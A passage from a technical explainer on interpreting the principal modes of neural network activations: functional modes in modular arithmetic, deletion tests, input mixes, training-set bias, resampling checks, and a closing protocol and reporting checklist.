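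To find out what such a direction does, Xu moved the weights slightly along it and measured how far the activations shifted for each pair of input numbers a and b. Xu calls the resulting function of the input a functional mode. For addition, Xu averaged this function over all pairs with the same sum and measured how much of its variation a single wave explained. The three leading directions scored 0.33, 0.16 and 0.40, against a stated baseline of 0.021. All three peaked at nearly the same frequency.

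That baseline is too low, because the score uses the best of 48 frequencies. Random noise would score about 0.09 on average. The scores of 0.33 and 0.40 are still well above this, but 0.16 is much less impressive. The agreement on frequency is better evidence than these scores.

Xu then tried three standard tools:

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Does one attention head hold most of the direction? | Largest share about 0.14 | 0.125 if spread evenly over 8 heads |
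| Do the activations shift along only a few directions? | Effective dimension about 40 | 128 units |
| Do leading directions affect the same features of a sparse autoencoder? | Overlap of 0.25 to 0.60 | No higher than for random directions |

A sparse autoencoder represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Xu concludes that tools that work on representations cannot detect the structure.

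The tests support a narrower conclusion. An effective dimension of 40 does not rule out a dominant mode. If one of 128 modes held 37% of the variance and the others shared the rest equally, the effective dimension would be about 41. When Xu applied principal component analysis to the activation shifts, the first component scored 0.67 at the same frequency, higher than any of the functional modes, so the structure was clearer with a tool that works on representations. Truong and colleagues had also found waves in the leading modes of the activations themselves, in a similar transformer trained on addition.

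The method also depends on knowing which waves to look for. For multiplication, the pattern appeared only after Xu reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication modulo 97 into addition. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more wave-like than the others, and for a² + b² no single set of waves worked. Xu reports these failures and claims nothing beyond modular arithmetic. The work does establish that a direction in which the weights move need not correspond to any single direction among the units, so the modes of the activations are an incomplete record of training.

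### The case for large modes

A readout trained on a frozen representation still learns fastest along the large modes, and it needs smaller weights to use them. Producing an output component of size a along mode k requires a weight of a/√λₖ, or a squared weight of a²/λₖ. An output of size 1 therefore requires a squared weight of 1/9 along a mode with eigenvalue 9, and 1 along a mode with eigenvalue 1. Any training method that favours small weights will favour the larger mode when both predict the label equally well. This is the best argument for using eigenvalues as importance scores, but it only shows what readouts tend to use, and there may be good reason for a particular trained readout to use other modes.

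Lampinen and colleagues observed this preference directly. They froze networks that had learned both the easy and the hard feature and trained new classifiers on the activations. The new label depended on both features, which were equally predictive of it. The classifiers relied on the two features equally when both were weakly predictive, but mostly on the easy one when both were strongly predictive. The variance a feature takes up in a network's activations can thus affect what a later network learns from them.

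Lampinen and colleagues also stress that the high-variance features in their networks played an important role in the output. Their results are a reason to pay attention to small modes as well as large ones.

### Testing a mode by deleting it

A deletion experiment checks whether a network uses a mode. The researcher computes the modes from one set of inputs and collects the directions to delete as the columns of a matrix U. For each input in a separate test set, the researcher then replaces the activations with

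Φ(x) − UUᵀ(Φ(x) − μ̂),

runs the rest of the network and measures how much the outputs or the accuracy change. The formula sets the scores on the deleted modes to their average and leaves all other scores alone. With a linear readout, the variance of the resulting change is exactly the readout-weighted variance of the deleted modes, provided they are population modes.

A mode's scores should be replaced with their average rather than with zero, because the effect of zeroing can come mostly from removing the mean. Suppose the output equals a unit with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Setting the unit to its mean changes the output by about 1 for a typical input, but setting it to zero shifts every output by about 5. The deletion should also be compared with others, because removing half the variance might do damage whichever directions it came from. Deleting a block of smaller modes with the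 same total variance is a fairer comparison than deleting one random direction, which usually holds very little variance.

In one of Lampinen and colleagues' networks, keeping only the two largest modes preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Removing the largest modes instead lowered accuracy on the easy feature before the hard one. This confirms that the network used its large modes for the easy feature and smaller ones for the hard feature. In Li and colleagues' experiments on language models, however, removing the 50 largest modes barely changed accuracy on science questions.

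Researchers can also change a score instead of deleting it. Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations with a feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of that difference to the activations. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input. The answer about the other feature didn't change unless the shift along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller shift than the easy one, as its lower variance would suggest.

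A deletion that does damage is easier to interpret than one that does none. Suppose one mode has score z, which is symmetric around zero, and another has score z² − 1. The scores are uncorrelated, but later layers could compute |z| from either. Deleting one mode might then do no damage, even though deleting both would. Damage can also be misleading, because the edited activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, and that alone may disrupt later layers.

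Sampling error weakens the test further. If a sample mode has a squared overlap of 0.5 with the population mode, a readout along the population mode keeps half of its signal after the sample mode is deleted. When eigenvalues are close, sampling error mixes their modes, so the result of deleting one of them depends on the particular sample. Modes with close eigenvalues should therefore be deleted together.

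In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues warn that even with better deletions, researchers may never test a small mode that matters, because they usually choose what to delete by looking at large modes or clear clusters. A strong change to one feature can also overwhelm the effect of another, making the first look like the only cause. They recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible and then checking which parts the known modes explain. In their example, deleting the first two modes would confirm that the network uses them for the easy feature, but only the remaining correct answers about the hard feature would show that the explanation was incomplete.

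## How should the inputs be chosen and the modes checked?

Every use of the modes, including a deletion test, starts from a set of inputs. Changing that set can change which mode comes first, even without sampling error.

### The mix of inputs

Suppose a layer separates two groups of inputs, questions and statements, whose mean activations lie a distance of 4 apart. If π is the share of questions among the inputs, this separation contributes a variance of

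16π(1 − π)

along the line between the two means. With equal shares the variance is 4, but when only 5% of the inputs are questions it is 0.76. If the layer also has a mode with variance 2 in a perpendicular direction, perhaps for sentence length, that mode comes second in the first case and first in the other. The network is the same in both.

The two modes switch order when about 14.6% of the inputs are questions, because both then have variance 2. At exactly that share their individual directions are undefined, and near it a researcher would need a very large sample to tell the modes apart.

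The best mix of inputs depends on the purpose. Natural shares suit a description of how the layer behaves in use, while equal shares suit a study of which distinctions it can make. Researchers can also change the mix afterwards by weighting the inputs, but they lose precision. Suppose a sample contains 500 questions and 9,500 statements. Giving each group half of the total weight makes each question count 19 times as much as each statement. The effective number of inputs, usually approximated as (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, then falls from 10,000 to 1,900, so collecting more questions would be better.

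The kind of input matters as well as the shares. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) measured how a layer's covariance changes between training data and unfamiliar data. It changed more in models trained on small datasets than in models pretrained on large ones, so it is riskier to apply modes from a model trained on a small dataset to new kinds of input.

### Why training inputs are a poor sample

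Φ depends on the training inputs because the weights were fitted to them, so the usual guarantees for sample modes no longer apply. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which two models have identical feature vectors at every training input but different ones elsewhere. The paper uses this case to prove that no calculation on the training inputs alone can recover a certain correction to the test error. The two models also have the same sample covariance, so the training inputs alone can't determine the population modes either.

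Image classifiers show a milder version of this problem. Late in training, the activations of each class often contract towards a single point (neural collapse). Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested whether this also happens on new images. They divided the average squared distance of the activations from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from their overall mean. Across five image datasets and several architectures, this ratio was much lower on training images than on test images, where it never became negligible.

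Misclassified images could have explained the difference, because an image that lands on the wrong class's point still counts as far from its own. Hui and colleagues therefore also measured each image's distance to the nearest of k cluster centres, ignoring the labels. The spread on test images was smaller by this measure in the network they tested this way, but it still did not collapse.

This difference between training and new images can change the spectrum a lot. In a ten-class network with 512 units, for example, the class means might produce nine modes of variance 1, with equal within-class variation in all directions. If the ratio of total within-class to total between-class variance is 0.001 on training images and 0.5 on new images, the effective dimension rises from 9.1 to 63. The training images would also exaggerate the gap after the ninth mode, making the leading subspace look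 easier to estimate than it is.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, compared class separation on training and unseen images during delayed generalisation on MNIST. When the network had fitted its training images but still misclassified many others, the classes were well separated on the training images but widely spread on unseen ones. The spread on unseen images shrank later, as test accuracy rose to 88%. Modes computed from training images would therefore have shown well-separated classes before the network separated them well on unseen images.

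Sakamoto and Sato also prove that the difference between the within-class variance on training inputs and in the population shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training inputs in the class. Their bound includes the norms of the weight matrices because the weights depend on those inputs. A bound for a fixed Φ would not need these norms. They scale the variance so that it can't exceed 1, but for a network of the size they trained and 6,000 images per class, as in the full MNIST dataset, the main term of the bound is at least 1.5 if the unspecified constant is 1. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect agreement in very large datasets, but it can't be used to certify the modes of a network like theirs.

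Results on training and new inputs sometimes agree. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that, when the classes are well separated, a particular two-stage training method produces both near-collapse and a small test error. On hard tasks, even the training inputs may not collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the within-class to between-class ratio was about 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. Hui and colleagues point out that models trained for less than one pass through their data will not show training-set collapse. Reusing training inputs may therefore matter less for large language models, although held-out text is still safer.

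Nam and colleagues computed their modes from training images but measured how well the modes expressed the labels on test images. They had to use test images for this measurement because a network that fits its training set perfectly produces outputs that match the training labels. The effective dimension of 11.2 that they found for MNIST came from training images, so new digits might give a higher value. Using held-out inputs for both steps avoids this uncertainty.

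### Inputs that depend on one another

Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so 100,000 tokens from 1,000 documents provide less information than 100,000 tokens from separate documents. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tokens per document and ρ is the correlation between two tokens from the same document. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.2 the design effect is 20.8, which makes the 100,000 tokens worth about 4,800 independent ones. Longer excerpts would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1,000/0.2 = 5,000. More documents would.

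The formula applies to the average of a single quantity, so it is only a heuristic for covariances, which average products of scores. For a mode's variance, if the scores are Gaussian, ρ² replaces ρ in the formula. In the example, this reduces the design effect to about 5 and raises the effective number to about 20,000.

The correlation ρ also differs between modes. For a mode that follows a document's topic, ρ might be 0.9, which makes the same tokens equivalent to only about 1,200 independent ones. For a mode that follows the current word, ρ may be close to zero and the equivalent number close to 100,000. These figures assume Gaussian data, and extreme activations can make them too high.

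It is safer to sample whole documents, so that every split or resample keeps a document's tokens together. The same applies to altered copies of one picture or repeated scans of one patient. Dhinagar and colleagues, for example, had 4,098 brain scans from 1,188 people and kept all of each person's scans in the same part of the data.

### Splitting the sample

To check whether the modes are stable, a researcher can divide the documents at random into halves A and B and compute the first k modes from each. If the columns of U_A and U_B are the two sets of directions, the agreement between their spans is

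‖U_AᵀU_B‖²/k,

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. It equals 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/p for random ones, or about 0.01 for five modes among 512 units. Suppose the agreement is high for k = 1, low for k = 2 and high again for k = 3. Modes 2 and 3 are then probably mixed with each other, and the researcher should interpret only their plane.

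Each half contains fewer inputs, so this check understates the full sample's accuracy. Suppose a 512-unit layer has one real mode of variance 3 among noise of variance 1, and the full sample has 4,096 independent inputs. The mode from each half has a squared overlap of 0.83 with the population mode. The errors in the two halves point in unrelated directions, so the cosine between the two sample modes is also about 0.83. The mode from the full sample has a squared overlap of 0.91 with the population mode.

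Comparing split halves can't reveal an error that affects both of them. If the researcher used training inputs or an unsuitable mix of inputs, a mode may match perfectly across the halves and still be misleading.

The same split can also check the eigenvalues. The researcher takes the directions from A and measures the variance of B's activations along them. This removes the upward bias that comes from choosing the directions with the most variance in A. The result estimates

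ûₖᵀΣûₖ = Σⱼ (ûₖ·vⱼ)²λⱼ,

which is a weighted average of the population eigenvalues, with vⱼ the population modes. For the first mode it is therefore too low unless the direction is exactly right. In the earlier example of a mode with variance 1.8, the sample eigenvalue was 2.36 and the variance on new inputs 1.37, so the true value lay between them. Held-out variance is also nearly useless for detecting a mixture of close modes, because mixing them barely changes it.

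### Cross-validated PCA

A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so neuroscientists need to separate the response to the picture from this noise. Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in mice that saw each of 2,800 natural images twice (*High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*). They computed the modes from the first set of responses, scored both sets on those modes and averaged the product of the two scores over the images. This average is the cross-validated eigenvalue, and noise that is independent between the two showings averages out of it. If a mode's scores contain a repeatable part with variance 2 and noise with variance 3, the ordinary eigenvalue is about 5 and the cross-validated one is about 2. They found that the cross-validated variance of the k-th mode fell roughly as 1/k.

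Most artificial networks produce exactly the same activations when they receive the same input again, so cross-validated PCA returns the ordinary eigenvalues. It doesn't correct the error from using too few inputs, because both sets of responses come from the same inputs. To use it on an artificial network, a researcher has to introduce some variation, such as a different crop of each picture or a paraphrase of each sentence. The result is the variance that survives that variation, so it depends on which variation the researcher chose.

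Dean Pospisil and Jonathan Pillow later reanalysed the mouse recordings with a different estimator. They found that two power laws fitted better than one and that the variances of the later modes fell off faster than Stringer and colleagues had reported. Estimating the spectrum is difficult partly because cross-validation removes noise from the scores but not from the directions, so the variances of neighbouring modes still mix. Chun and colleagues avoid estimating directions by applying the idea behind cross-validation to spectral moments. When noise is correlated across units or inputs, their method alternates between two sets of measurements within each product.

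### Resampling and shuffling

A bootstrap repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the original documents, with replacement, and recomputes the modes. The spread of the results estimates how much the eigenvalues and directions would change in another sample. Modes can swap order or flip sign between resamples, so the researcher should compare subspaces or match the modes before averaging.

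The bootstrap is good at detecting modes that depend on very few inputs. If a single extreme input creates a mode of its own, that mode disappears from the roughly 37% of bootstrap samples that leave the input out. But the first mode of Llama-3.1-8B, which came mainly from first positions, would not disappear this way, because every text has a first position.

The bootstrap also fails when the number of units is comparable to the number of inputs. With 512 units of pure noise and 2,048 inputs, the largest sample eigenvalue is about 2.25, although the true value is 1. The largest bootstrap eigenvalue averages at least 2.25, because it is again measured along whichever direction happens to vary most in each resample. A narrow bootstrap interval around 2.25 would therefore exclude the true value.

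A permutation test estimates the eigenvalues that chance alone would produce. The researcher shuffles each unit's activations across inputs, independently of the other units, and recomputes the eigenvalues. This preserves each unit's variance but breaks the correlations between units. A real eigenvalue above 95% of the shuffled ones is evidence that the units vary together. Unlike the simplest formula for the noise bulk, the test allows for units with different variances. For text, the researcher should shuffle whole documents, because shuffling single tokens would also remove the dependence within documents and make the test too easy to pass.

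The test can miss real modes in two ways. If one unit has very high variance and is uncorrelated with the rest, it forms a mode by itself, but shuffling doesn't change its variance, so the shuffled eigenvalue is just as large. A dominant first mode can also hide the second. Suppose ten units each have variance 1 and the first mode has eigenvalue 9. The other nine eigenvalues add up to 1, so none can exceed 1, while the second shuffled eigenvalue will usually be slightly above 1. Removing the first mode before testing the second solves this problem.

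Passing the test is weak evidence in a trained network, because its units are almost always correlated. Stricter null hypotheses are even easier to reject. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) derives how large the ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues can be by chance if all the underlying strengths are equal. For a 10 by 10 Gram matrix of vectors with 100 million coordinates, a ratio of 1.01 is significant at the one-in-a-million level. That rules out exactly equal strengths, but a 1% gap may still be too small to determine a direction reliably.

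### Untrained networks and other seeds

To test whether training produced a mode, which these checks don't show, the researcher runs the same inputs through the network with its initial random weights. A mode that also appears with random weights, such as one for image brightness, may come from the inputs and the architecture. The first mode of Pythia-160M passes this test because its share of the variance is far smaller with random weights, though this doesn't show that the mode is useful. Another control is to train the network on shuffled labels, as Göring and colleagues did.

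Retraining from several random seeds shows whether a mode is specific to one run. The units of two networks have no natural correspondence, so comparing directions makes no sense, but the researcher can compare the scores that the modes give to the same held-out inputs. For a block of k modes in each network, the measure is

‖S₁ᵀS₂/n‖²/k,

where S₁ and S₂ are n by k matrices of scores whose columns are uncorrelated and have variance one. It equals 1 if the two blocks contain the same functions. Estimating the modes of the two networks from different documents prevents shared sampling error from inflating the agreement.

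Split-half agreement within one network is the baseline for judging agreement between seeds. If the modes from two halves of the data agree only at 0.7 for one network, a similar value between seeds doesn't show that the seeds learned different things. Modes that do differ between seeds may still support the same outputs, since networks can compute the same function with many representations. Agreement between seeds doesn't make a mode meaningful, because every run can reproduce the same quirk of the inputs.

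### Two artefacts on test inputs

Nam and colleagues measured how much of a target the leading modes express. They summed the squared correlations between the target and each leading mode function. On test inputs, the mode functions are no longer exactly uncorrelated, so the sum counts some of the target twice and can exceed 1.

Suppose the target equals the first mode function, and the second has a correlation of 0.6 with the first on the test inputs. The squared correlations with the target then sum to 1 + 0.36 = 1.36. Nam and colleagues corrected this with QR orthogonalisation, which removes from each function whatever the earlier ones already express and then rescales it. After this step, the second function contributes nothing and the sum is 1.

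The repair preserves the span of the first k functions, so the cumulative total for each k is meaningful, but each mode's contribution depends on the order in which the modes are taken. If the target were the second function instead, the first would contribute 0.36 and the second only 0.64. Starting with the largest mode therefore attributes anything that large and small modes share to the large ones.

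The other artefact appears when there are many modes. A function measured on n test inputs is a list of n numbers, so any n linearly independent modes can be combined to reproduce it exactly. Nam and colleagues had 10,000 test images, and for layers with more than 10,000 units the measure reached exactly 1 at 10,000 modes, as it would have with random labels.

Chance inflates the measure well before that point. The first k modes express about k/n of a target unrelated to them, so 1,000 modes and 10,000 images give a score of about 0.1. Nam and colleagues limited their plots to around 1,000 modes for this reason. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels shows how much of a score is due to chance. Fitting a readout on some of the test inputs and scoring it on the others avoids the problem more directly.

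### A protocol

1. Before computing any modes, define the population of inputs, including the share of each group and, for text, which token positions count.
2. Collect inputs that the network did not train on. Divide them by document, person or source image into parts A, B and C.
3. Compute centred modes from A and B separately. Group modes that the two halves mix, using the gaps between eigenvalues as a guide.
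4. Measure the variance of C along the modes from A. Bootstrap whole documents, and compare the eigenvalues with shuffled activations.
5. Repeat the analysis with another reasonable mix of inputs and without the most extreme inputs.
6. Repeat it on the untrained network and, if possible, on at least three retrained ones.
7. Name a mode or block only if it passes these checks. Use C to test the name against labels and to run deletion tests.

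A paper that interprets modes should report:

- the layer, the training checkpoint and any centring or scaling of the units;
- the source and mix of the inputs, and whether any were training data;
- the numbers of units, inputs and independent documents;
- the leading eigenvalues with their gaps, and their variances on held-out inputs;
- the split-half agreement for each mode or block that the paper names;
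- the results for the untrained network, other seeds and other mixes;
- the number of modes and test inputs behind any measure of fit, with its value for shuffled labels.
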